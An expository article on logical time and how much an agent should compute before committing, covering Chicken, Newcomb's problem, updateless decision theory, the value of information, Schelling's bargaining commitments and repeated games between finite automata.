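# Logical time and how much to compute before committing

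## Commitments, predictors and facts that can be computed

Logical time is an informal ordering of computations, in which one computation comes later than another if it depends on the other's result or has taken account of it. Decision theorists use the idea to think about agents that reason before they act and whose reasoning others can foresee. The practical question is how much such an agent should compute before it commits. A commitment is a choice made now that fixes what the agent will do later, whatever it learns in the meantime. Deliberation, meaning computation before a choice without new observations of the outside world, usually improves a plan. It can also leave the agent worse off, because a rival may foresee what the agent will work out and respond to it.

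Economists and game theorists have studied commitment since the 1950s, and for several decades they have also studied the resources that computation uses. Work that combines the two under the name of logical time is newer. Much of it is essays and comments on the web forum LessWrong, where contributors argue from small worked examples more often than from theorems.

### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

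In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The numbers in the table stand for how much each player values each outcome, with the row player's number first.

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Go straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, they are in equilibrium, because the driver who goes straight would fall from 3 to 2 by swerving, and the one who swerves would fall from 1 to 0 by going straight. The same holds with the roles reversed, so Chicken has two such equilibria. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could move from 2 to 3 by going straight. In a third equilibrium, each driver decides by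 tossing a fair coin. Both options then average 1.5, and the drivers crash one time in four. The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach, and drivers who aim at different ones can end up with 0 each.

A commitment can determine who swerves. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses the stock example of a driver who throws out the steering wheel. The other driver sees this and swerves, since swerving now gives 1 and going straight gives 0. The first driver gets 3 because they gave up the option to swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, both get 0.

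In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, though both players would rather have 3 each. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help the player who makes it, because the other player defects and takes 5. A promise to cooperate only if the other does would help, but to keep it a player needs a way to know what the other will choose.

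### Newcomb's problem

A predictor is an agent or device that acts on a forecast of what another agent will choose. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

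Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100 about every kind of agent. Those who take one box then average $990,000, and those who take both average $11,000. One-boxers do better on average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

Many philosophers would still take both boxes. Their view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the probabilities used to value an option must reflect what the option would cause. The million is already in the opaque box or it is not, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, counts the choice as evidence about what the predictor did and recommends taking one box. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) considers a version in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. He calls taking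 both rational, but grants that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box gets a million dollars, while most who take both get $1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose theory Schwarz is discussing, think that record shows that taking one box is rational. Two-boxers reply that the predictor gave better options to people who were going to choose badly.

Both camps can agree that an agent able to bind itself before the predictor makes the forecast should commit to taking one box. This holds under causal decision theory too, because a commitment made then helps cause the million to be there. The predictor responds to the agent's disposition at the time of the forecast, so the later act cannot affect whether the million is there.

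### A coin toss and a digit of pi

If someone tosses a fair coin and covers it, no amount of thought will reveal how it landed, and somebody has to look. A person without a computer might also give a probability of one half to the millionth decimal digit of pi being odd, and accept an even bet on it. But the definition of pi already fixes that digit, so a computation can produce it without any observation. Whether the digit is odd is a logical fact, a truth that can be settled by computation or proof alone. A person who has not yet done the computation has logical uncertainty about it.

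The textbook rules of probability cover the coin but not the digit. They spread probability over the cases that could consistently be true. The coin has two such cases, but the digit has only one, so under these rules the right answer must have probability 1 from the start. An agent that fully obeyed them would be logically omniscient, meaning it would already know every consequence of what it knew. Answering "one half" for the digit is sensible but breaks the rules, so we need another account of what such probabilities should be and how they should change as the computation proceeds. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) calls this an open problem and uses a placeholder for the answer. A later essay, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), rates logical induction as the best theory of such probabilities so far. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns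 probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them the longer it runs. However, the essay notes that the theory gives essentially no guarantees about the quality of beliefs after a short run.

Logical facts matter here because another agent's choice may be one, just as a digit of pi is. If a rival is a deterministic computer program, anyone with its source code, its input and enough computing time can find out what it will do by running it. An agent can therefore learn its rival's move by computing it, without observing it.

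### Choosing a policy before the coin lands

A policy specifies an act for each thing the agent might learn. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the best policy requires an act that looks absurd when the time comes. Omega, a being known to be honest and able to compute what people would do, says that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin will not be tossed again and Omega will not come back.

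By the time Omega asks, paying is a pure loss of $100. Before the toss the sums look different:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.
- Refuse if asked: $0, because Omega then pays nothing on heads.

Someone who knew of the game in advance could ensure they would pay by making a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they refused. Nesov rules this out by having the agent first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so only its own way of reasoning can make it pay. He leaves readers to decide whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual can count as winning.

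In this case, an agent that follows causal decision theory would sign the contract if offered it before Omega made its prediction, but would refuse to pay if asked after tails. An updateless agent avoids this conflict by choosing the policy that looked best before some information arrived and keeping to it afterwards.

That makes the decision depend heavily on what the agent believed beforehand. One commenter on the post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet one or the other and must settle its policy first. With the amounts in Nesov's story, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33 per cent. Nesov's defenders replied that No-mega is very unlikely once Omega has appeared. Another commenter objected that an updateless agent is not supposed to take Omega's appearance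 into account. The usual answer is that the agent may still act differently in different circumstances, but the weights it uses to judge the whole policy stay fixed.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai's 2009 essay was the first statement of updateless decision theory (UDT). It is written from the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output Y. The world is a program that calls S as it runs. The agent may not know which program its world is, so it has a list of candidates. When it chooses Y, it chooses what S returns wherever any of these programs calls S with input X.

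McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out formally. Let E be a possible execution history, a full record of how all the candidate programs run, and let U(E) be its value to the agent. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that E would be the history if the algorithm returned Y on input X. UDT 1.0 computes, for each possible Y,

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all E,

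and returns the Y with the highest total. M is Dai's placeholder, which he called a "mathematical intuition". It has to estimate, among other things, how Omega's forecast varies with the algorithm's output, and the theory does not say how.

In the counterfactual mugging, the algorithm starts with $100 and receives the input "tails", but it still considers the world in which the coin landed heads. If M treats Omega as reliable, returning "pay" leaves $0 in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves $100 in both worlds. The difference is Nesov's $4,950, so the algorithm pays without any contract.

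In 2010 Dai found a flaw. Imagine two copies of the algorithm, one of which receives the input 1 and the other the input 2. Each must answer A or B, and each earns $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. Under UDT 1.0 the copy with input 1 asks only what follows from its own answer, and that depends on what the copy with input 2 does, which the rule leaves to M. One can choose an M that makes the copies differ, but then M has done the coordinating. UDT 1.1 evaluates whole policies instead. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs it computes

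EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all E,

finds the best mapping, and only then looks up the output for the input it has received. In the example there are four mappings. "A on 1, B on 2" and its mirror image earn $20 in total, the other two earn nothing, and since both copies run the same code they break the tie in the same way.

Both versions of UDT hold the policy fixed when a coin lands, but not when a computation finishes. An agent that thinks for longer gets a better M and chooses by it, which amounts to updating on what it has worked out. (Dai's later UDT2 also chooses how long to think.) This updating is harmless when only coins are involved, but it matters when the computation concerns someone who is thinking about the agent.

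### The dilemma

*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it (2010), includes the following game in a list of unsolved problems. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total more than $10, neither player gets anything; otherwise each gets the sum they wrote. Two equally able players can presumably settle on $5 each. But if one player, Strong, has enough computing power to simulate the other, Weak, then Strong can learn what Weak will write and write whatever is left of the $10, which is the best reply to any demand Weak could make. Weak knows Strong will do this and therefore writes $9. Strong sees this in the simulation and writes $1, because asking for more would leave Strong with nothing.

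Strong makes no mistake given what it has learned, but being able to learn it cost Strong $4. The same thing can happen in Chicken. In the discussion of *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one commenter said they would go straight against an opponent with vastly more computing power, because the opponent would simulate this and swerve.

Nesov saw no puzzle in the demand game. He objected in a comment on cousin_it's post that Weak was by stipulation a "$9 rock", and nobody can get more than $1 from a rock. Dai replied thirteen years later that Weak is reasoning, and reaches $9 only because Strong will look at the answer and then adapt to it. The crux is whether Weak's demand depends on Strong's disposition, just as the contents of the opaque box depend on the disposition of the person who faces it. If it does, Strong loses money by being disposed to give way.

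Before running the simulation, Strong might then choose a policy of writing $5 whatever it shows. This works against a Weak who can foresee it, because Weak now earns nothing by demanding $9 and $5 by demanding $5. Dai says the seemingly obvious lesson is to do something like this, being updateless about logical facts as well as about coins. He adds that how to do so without running into other issues is still an open problem.

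Some of those issues appear as soon as Strong tries. Strong may meet a real rock, a program that writes $9 for reasons that have nothing to do with Strong, and then the firm policy gets Strong $0 instead of $1. Weak may also have misjudged Strong, or settled on $9 before thinking about Strong at all, and then both get nothing. A subtler policy would yield to rocks and stand firm against schemers. But to write one, Strong must first work out a lot about players like Weak, and each step of that work brings Strong closer to discovering that Weak will demand $9, the fact Strong was trying not to act on. Choosing a policy after very little thought avoids this problem, but the policy then rests on beliefs that may be very poor.

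Kokotajlo describes the agent's problem as deciding how long to think about game theory, and about what various programs will output, before making commitments. Clock time does not determine who committed first. If Strong runs the simulation on Tuesday and its demand takes account of Weak's, Weak has moved first, even though Weak does not write down its $9 demand until Friday.

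## How knowing more can leave a player worse off, 1956 to 1995

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision for someone who decides alone. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, names two forerunners: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. The assumptions in Good's proof show where other people can make knowing more a disadvantage.

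### Good's theorem

A decision maker must choose one of several acts A_j. What an act is worth to her depends on which of several states S_i is the true one. She gives the states probabilities P(S_i), and U(A_j, S_i) is the utility of act A_j in state S_i. Before choosing, she may make an observation whose possible results are e_k. If she chooses without looking, she can expect

max over j of Σ_i P(S_i) × U(A_j, S_i).

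Each P(S_i) is an average over the possible results, Σ_k P(e_k) × P(S_i | e_k), so the same quantity equals

max over j of Σ_k P(e_k) × Σ_i P(S_i | e_k) × U(A_j, S_i).

If she looks first, she can pick the best act separately for each result, and can expect

Σ_k P(e_k) × max over j of Σ_i P(S_i | e_k) × U(A_j, S_i).

The only difference is where the "max" stands. Without looking, she must use one act for every result, but after looking she can use a different act for each or still use the same one. Looking first is therefore at least as good, and it is strictly better unless some single act is best whichever result comes up. If she wins $10 for calling a covered coin correctly, she can expect $5 without looking and $10 after looking.

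The theorem concerns expectations, so a true observation may still mislead her on a particular occasion. It also rests on several assumptions:

- Looking costs nothing, and doesn't change what an act is worth in a given state.
- Looking doesn't change how probable the states are.
- Every act that was open to her before she looked is still open afterwards.
- Once she has the result e_k, she replaces P(S_i) with P(S_i | e_k) and takes the act that now looks best. What she gets after one result doesn't depend on what she would have done after another.

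Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. The counterfactual mugging violates the last assumption on the list, because what the agent gets on heads depends on what it would do on tails. Omega's announcement is true and free, yet an agent that hears it and then does what looks best ends up poorer on average than one that had to answer beforehand.

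### A firm that can see its rival's output

Knowing more can leave a player worse off even without a strange predictor. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product and have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If B expects A to produce a units, B earns most by producing (12 − a)/2, and the same rule holds for A. When neither firm can see the other's output before choosing its own, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 4 units, so the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

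If A produces first and B sees how much, B will still produce (12 − a)/2. The price will then also be (12 − a)/2, so A will earn a × (12 − a)/2, which is largest when a is 6. B then produces 3, the price falls to 3, A earns 18 and B earns 9. Economists call A a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such markets in the 1930s.

B's profit is 7 lower because it can see A's output. In Good's terms, A's output is the state that B is uncertain about, and A raised it from 4 to 6 because B was going to look. Game theorists say that information has negative value when a player does worse because it can learn something and others know that it can.

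B might announce that it will produce 4 whatever it sees. If A believed this, A's best output would be 4 and each firm would earn 16. But once A has produced 6, B earns only 8 by producing 4 and 9 by producing 3. A can work this out, so the announcement changes nothing unless B can bind itself.

### Insurance that an announcement destroys

Information can also do harm without changing any state, by removing an option. Suppose a coin toss will give Ann $100 if it lands heads and Bob $100 if it lands tails. Each values a sum of money at its square root, so $100 is worth 10, $50 is worth about 7.07 and nothing is worth 0. If they agree to share the money before they know the result, each gets a certain $50. If somebody reveals the result before they agree, the winner has no reason to share, so each faces an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5. A certain $25 is also worth 5, so each would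 give up as much as $25 of their $50 to keep the result hidden until they had agreed.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, made the general argument using a model in which people trade claims to next year's corn, each paying out in only one of two possible states. If the true state is announced before any trading, people who hold mostly claims on the other state can't exchange them for claims that pay. He concluded that risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. Once they hold the claims they want, the announcement does no harm, but it also does no good if nobody can change what they produce.

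His numerical example compares the gain when one trader learns the future with the gain when everyone does. Identical traders each have 100 units of corn now, and next year each will have 200 with probability 0.6 or 80 with probability 0.4. Utility is the logarithm of this year's corn plus the logarithm of next year's, which gives an expected utility of 9.537. A trader who alone learns next year's state can sell the claims that are about to become worthless, at prices that do not yet reflect the news, and this raises expected utility to 10.210. Speculating on the coming change in prices raises it to 10.883. If everyone learns the state, however, prices adjust until each trader is content with the corn they already had, and expected utility stays at 9.537. People therefore have a reason to spend resources on information that is worth nothing to them as a group.

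This conclusion changes when traders can also produce. Suppose each trader can invest one unit of corn now and get 2.5 units next year, but only in whichever of the two states they choose when investing. A public announcement of the state before they invest lets them all choose correctly. They must weigh this gain against the insurance they lose.

Hirshleifer distinguished facts that will come out by themselves, such as tomorrow's weather, from facts that stay hidden until somebody works them out. His examples of the second kind include the millionth digit of pi. He found the analysis essentially the same for both kinds, so Ann and Bob could have bet on an uncomputed digit. They would then have no outsider to pay for silence, since either of them could spoil the insurance by computing the digit.

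### Binding oneself and staying out of reach

Firm B needed a way to bind itself to its announcement. Fifteen years before Hirshleifer's paper, Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had described how bargainers do this. He considered a deal in which both sides prefer any price within some range to no sale, and each knows that the other would give way rather than lose the sale. Suppose that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic's weakness is that the seller may find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet.

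In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it in practice.

Schelling's later book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes commitments, threats and promises as a single kind of move, in which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of its own payoffs. One of his examples is the following game, with Row's payoff first.

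| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays i** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Row plays ii** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Suppose Column moves first and Row sees the move. Row will answer I with i and II with ii, so Column gets 5 from I and 2 from II. Column therefore plays I, and Row gets 2. Now suppose that before Column moves, Row accepts a penalty of 5 for playing i. Row's payoffs in the top row fall to −3 and −4, so Row will play ii whatever Column does. Column now gets 1 from I and 2 from II, so it plays II. Row gets 5 and never incurs the penalty, so it gains 3 even though the penalty only lowered its payoffs.

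A commitment works only on someone who learns of it in time. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding, so whoever speaks first wins. But if the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. A bargainer may gain an advantage if the other side knows he cannot be reached, because no message can deter him from committing himself.

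The 1960 book has several cases in which people are worse off because a threat or an order can reach them. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo has no motive to torture his prisoner until the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo wants her, and he can now threaten to torture her brother unless she gives in. She would have been better off not coming. In another case, a motorist at a busy crossing avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic. If the motorist clearly saw a signal and drove on, the policeman would have to give him a ticket, but a driver who didn't see it seems merely stupid. The glance does no harm in itself, but it makes driving on worse for the motorist, contrary to Good's assumption that looking doesn't change the worth of each act.

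### When both sides commit

Schelling's crossed letters do not explain why sensible people would run the risk. Vincent Crawford offered an answer in a 1982 model. Two bargainers each announce what share of a sum they want. If the demands are incompatible, each learns the penalty they would suffer for backing down, and must decide whether to do so without knowing the other's penalty. Both know in advance how likely each possible penalty is. A bargainer whose penalty is too high to make backing down worthwhile is committed, and if both are committed to incompatible demands, neither gets anything.

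A simplified version shows why both people may try to commit to a high demand. Two people are to divide $10, and each asks for either $5 or $8. Anyone who asks for $8 has a 50% chance of being unable to lower that demand, and both people then find out who is stuck. If only one is stuck, the other gives way. If neither is stuck, they take $5 each.

- If both ask for $5, each gets $5.
- If only one asks for $8, that person averages $6.50 and the other averages $3.50.
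- If both ask for $8, each averages $3.75, and one time in four they get nothing.

Each player does better by asking for $8 whatever the other does, so both ask for it and both average less than $5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the chance of getting stuck rises above 60 per cent, the game becomes Chicken, in which each player wants to commit only if the other does not. Discussions of commitment races, from 2019 on, start from the same problem.

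Not every model of this kind leads to disagreement. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* also starts from Schelling's idea that conceding is costly, but makes the cost depend on the demands. Familiar bargainers, who would renegotiate a wasteful outcome, agree immediately, although the model also has equilibria with delay.

### Commitments seen through noise

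The examples so far assume that the follower sees the leader's move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. A simpler version of the duopoly, in which A can produce only 4 or 6 and B only 3 or 4, shows why. A's earnings come first in each cell.

| | B produces 3 | B produces 4 |
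|---|---|---|
| **A produces 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |
| **A produces 6** | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |

If B sees A's output perfectly, it answers 4 with 4 and 6 with 3. A would earn 16 by producing 4 and 18 by producing 6, so it produces 6. If B misreads A's output one time in a hundred, there is no equilibrium in which A is certain to produce 6. B would expect 6, dismiss any reading of 4 as a mistake and produce 3 regardless, so A could switch to 4 and earn 20. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is the one where both produce 4, as if B could see nothing.

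van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a randomised equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In the example, A produces 6 in 99 cases out of 100 and 4 in the remaining one. B answers a reading of 6 with 3. A reading of 4 is now equally likely to be a true 4 or a misread 6, so B has no preference between its two outputs, and it produces 3 about 49 per cent of the time. That frequency is just what makes A indifferent between 4 and 6. A earns 17.97 on average, almost the 18 it would earn with a perfect view.

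Real players might not end up there, since B has no positive reason to randomise in just those proportions. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, tested Bagwell's example in many models of evolution and learning, and found that almost all of them allow the outcome without a first-mover advantage and that many select it. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, however, used four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of differing quality, and the behaviour of experienced players did not support his result. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that with generic payoffs (roughly, without coincidental ties) at least one of the outcomes possible without noise survives when the noise is small.

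A small fee for observing the leader can remove the value of commitment, just as noise can. In many standard games, according to *The Fragility of Commitment*, a follower who must pay a little to observe the leader ends up in the same equilibrium as one who cannot observe. If the follower B is sure what the leader A will do, B won't pay to check, so A gains nothing by committing. Commitment regains its value when the players are less than fully rational. The result matters for an agent that must compute a rival's move to learn it, because computing also uses resources.

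### Knowing, and others knowing that one knows

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected to the usual way of showing that information can hurt. The two duopolies are different games, since moving from one to the other lets B see and also lets A know that B can see. Neyman argued that the two situations should be compared within one larger game, in which players may be unsure what the others know. He then proved that a player whose information improves, while everyone else's stays the same, cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

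One can build such a larger game from the two firms. Suppose B sees A's output with probability p, and A knows p but not whether B can see on this occasion. In equilibrium A produces 12/(3 − p), which rises from 4 when p is 0 to 6 when p is 1. When p is one half, A produces 4.8, and B produces 3.6 and earns 12.96 whether or not it can see. As p rises, B earns less because A produces more, even on the occasions when B cannot see. For any given output by A, seeing it can only help B. If A mistakenly produces 5 when everyone expects 4, a B that can see cuts its output to 3.5 and earns 12.25, while a B that cannot see earns 12.

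The same is true of the insurers. If Ann peeks at the coin and Bob does not suspect it, she keeps the $100 when she has won and shares when she has lost, so her average rises from 7.07 to 8.54. If Bob knows that she has peeked, he realises that she will offer to share only when she has lost, which means he has won. He therefore refuses, and both averages fall back to 5.

Neyman's theorem is little help to a player whose abilities are public. Firm B would earn more if A thought it uninformed, but for that it must convince A that it has not looked and will not look before it chooses. Schelling similarly observed in 1960 that no player can persuasively commit himself to forget something. Ann and Bob can watch the covered coin together to make sure nobody looks, but if they had bet on a digit of pi, each would have to take the other's word that nobody had worked it out.

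## Players with limited machines, 1985 to 2001

Hirshleifer's traders and Schelling's bargainers could effortlessly work out anything that followed from what they knew. In the 1980s a few game theorists began to model players with limited computing power. Robert Aumann had suggested in 1981 that a finite automaton, a simple theoretical model of a computer, could represent a player in a repeated game. Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein took up the idea independently and with different aims.

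### Strategies as machines

A finite automaton is always in one of a finite number of states. To describe one that plays a repeated game, we list its states, say which one it starts in, and give two rules. The first gives the action for each state. The second gives the next state, based on the current state and what the other player has just done. The automaton's size is its number of states.

Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, needs two states. The machine cooperates in the friendly state and defects in the hostile state. It starts in the friendly state, and after each round it goes to the friendly state if the other player cooperated and to the hostile state if the other player defected. The grim trigger strategy has the same two states but can never leave the hostile one. A strategy that punishes each defection with three rounds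 of defection and then returns to cooperating needs four states, because it must count the rounds of punishment.

### Too small to count

Suppose two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma for exactly 100 rounds, with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0. In the last round, neither player's choice can affect later play, so both defect. Round 99 then can't influence round 100, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In every Nash equilibrium each player gets 100 in total, though both would have got 300 by cooperating throughout.

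Now limit both players to machines with fewer than 100 states, and suppose that both use the grim trigger. The only way to get more than 300 against it is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which gives 302. Defecting from round 99 onwards gives exactly 300, and starting earlier gives less. But a machine that first defects in round 100 must be able to tell that round from the 99 before it. The rival has cooperated all along, so its moves give no clue, and the machine needs a separate state for each round. With fewer than 100 states neither player can gain by changing machine, so cooperation throughout is an equilibrium. (Tit-for-tat would not do here, because it forgives. A 50-state machine that defects in every fiftieth round earns 301 against it.)

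Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved something much stronger. His later survey gives the exact statement. Let T be the number of rounds, and let m₁ and m₂ be the largest machines the two players may use. For every positive integer k there is a number T₀ such that, if T is at least T₀ and

T^(1/k) ≤ min(m₁, m₂) ≤ max(m₁, m₂) ≤ T^k,

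the game has an equilibrium, in which the players may choose their machines at random, with an average payoff per round within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. With k = 10 and the payoffs above, each player averages at least 2.9 in a long enough game, even if both may use machines with as many as T¹⁰ states.

A machine of that size can easily count to T, so its size alone doesn't explain the cooperation. In constructions of such equilibria, the players open with randomly chosen sequences of moves that they must keep track of later, which takes up the states they would need for counting. There are 2ⁿ different sequences of n moves, so a fairly short opening can occupy a very large machine. This stops working when machines can be exponentially large in the number of rounds. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, notes that if every player may use at least e^(cT) states,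 for a constant c that depends on the game, the equilibrium payoffs are those of the unrestricted game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means defection in every round. His *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) shows that cooperation is possible even if only one of the two players has a machine well below exponential size.

The limit on their machines thus works like a commitment for these players. Either player would gain a little if it alone could count to the end of the game without the other noticing, but if both have unlimited machines and know it, both lose nearly all the gains from cooperation.

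### When states cost something

Neyman's players may use any machine up to the permitted size, with no penalty for unused states. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein 1986) replaces the size limit with a tiny penalty for each state in a player's machine. The penalty applies in every period of an infinitely repeated game, whether or not the machine uses that state. A player cares first about its average payoff, and prefers the smaller machine only when the averages are equal. In equilibrium, neither player wants to switch to another machine at any stage of play.

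If both players use the grim trigger, they always cooperate and neither machine enters its hostile state. Each player can therefore drop that state, keep its average payoff of 3 and save the fee. But the remaining machine cooperates unconditionally, and the best reply to it is to defect every time. Two tit-for-tat machines have the same problem. The players could use the hostile state by defecting in the first round and cooperating from then on, but they will drop it once that round is over.

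A threat can survive only if the machine carries it out with states that it uses anyway. Rubinstein showed that this rules out most of the equilibria that a repeated game usually has. Play between finite machines eventually settles into a cycle, and he proved that within it the players always change their actions at the same time. If only one player changed, the other could use that change to keep track of time and save a state. So either both players do the same thing in every round of the cycle, or one cooperates and the other defects in every round.

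Cycles that include mutual cooperation then fail for another reason. To deter a defection, a machine must jump to another point of the cycle, so that the defector misses a stretch that is better than average. That stretch must contain another round of mutual cooperation, which needs its own deterrent, and a finite cycle has too few such stretches to deter every defection.

With the payoffs used here, the remaining equilibria are constant defection, which gives each player 1, and cycles in which the players take turns exploiting each other and both average more than 1. If they alternate every round, each averages 2.5. A machine whose turn it is to exploit its rival stays in that state until the rival cooperates, so the threat needs no extra states. Mutual cooperation, which would give each player 3, is not an equilibrium.

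Limited machines therefore make cooperation possible in Neyman's model but impossible in Rubinstein's, because only Rubinstein's model penalizes idle states. The grim trigger's hostile state deters defection without ever being used, so even a tiny penalty for keeping it gives a player reason to drop it, which removes the deterrent. Rubinstein called his measure of complexity naive because it counts states and ignores how complicated the rules for moving between them are. He also made the penalty vanishingly small for simplicity. In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) let preferences depend on payoffs and complexity more generally, and still found strong conditions that any equilibrium must meet.

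### What a much larger machine gains

Strong's advantage over Weak in the demand game was its computing power. In the working paper *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1993), Ben-Porath asked how much larger a player's machine must be than its rival's to profit from the rival's limits in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

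In matching pennies, the simplest case, each player shows heads or tails, and the second wins $1 from the first if the coins match and loses $1 if they don't. Without limits on their machines, both players choose at random and win nothing on average. In the limited version, the game repeats forever, and the first player's machine has n states while the second's has m. Only finitely many machines have n states, so if m is large enough, the second player can use a machine that identifies the first player's machine from its moves. The second player can then predict every move and win every round.

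That takes an enormous machine. Ben-Porath proved that if the logarithm of m becomes negligible compared with n as both grow, the larger machine's advantage disappears in the limit. For example, a machine with n¹⁰ states gains almost nothing from its size when n is large. The smaller player can toss a coin n times and repeat the resulting sequence for ever, which needs only n states. Started from any one of its states, the larger machine can do well against only an exponentially small share of the possible sequences. Having m states to start from multiplies that share by at most m, so m must be exponentially large to make a difference. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) puts the threshold for matching pennies at about 2ⁿ states. Even with around 1.999ⁿ states, the larger machine wins nearly every round.

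The defence works because the smaller player chooses its machine at random. If the rival knew which machine that was, it could predict every move, and Ben-Porath showed that it could then win every round with a machine of the same size.

In matching pennies it is always good to be the predictor, because the predicted player can make no demand that the predictor would do better to accept. In games that are not zero-sum, however, an exponentially larger machine changes only the minimum each player can get in an equilibrium of the repeated game. In Chicken that minimum is 1 for both players, however large their machines are, because either can secure 1 by swerving. A larger machine therefore does not change the set of equilibrium payoffs, and the theory does not predict which driver will swerve.

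Ben-Porath also distinguished the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing it. All these models limit only the machine that carries out the strategy. The player who selects the machine can compare every available one without effort.

### Bargaining over problems nobody has solved

Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm, two computer scientists, moved the limit to the thinking that comes before a choice. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, describe two delivery companies, each with its own lorries and its own deliveries to make. Finding the cheapest routes is so hard that neither company can solve its problem exactly. They might save money by pooling their lorries and deliveries, but then someone has to find good routes for the combined problem, which is just as hard. The model runs as follows:

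1. Each company has a fixed number of computing steps before a deadline. It can spend each step on its own problem, on the other company's problem or on the joint problem.
2. Its algorithm always has some workable solution ready, and the solution gets better or stays the same with each step. From past runs, both companies know how likely each improvement is, given the results so far.
3. The companies compute at the same time, without communicating.
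4. At the deadline, one company makes a single offer: it will use its own solution to the joint problem and pay the other a stated amount.
5. If the other accepts, the proposer keeps the rest of the value. If not, each company falls back on the solution it has found for its own problem.

A computing step on a company's own problem raises its fallback, and a step on the joint problem raises the amount there is to divide. A step on the other company's problem produces no routes the first company will use, but it can still be worth taking because it helps the proposer estimate the other's fallback and so the lowest offer the other will accept. Larson and Sandholm called this strategic deliberation. In *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents* and related work, they applied the idea to bidders, who may use computing time to estimate what an item is worth to their competitors.

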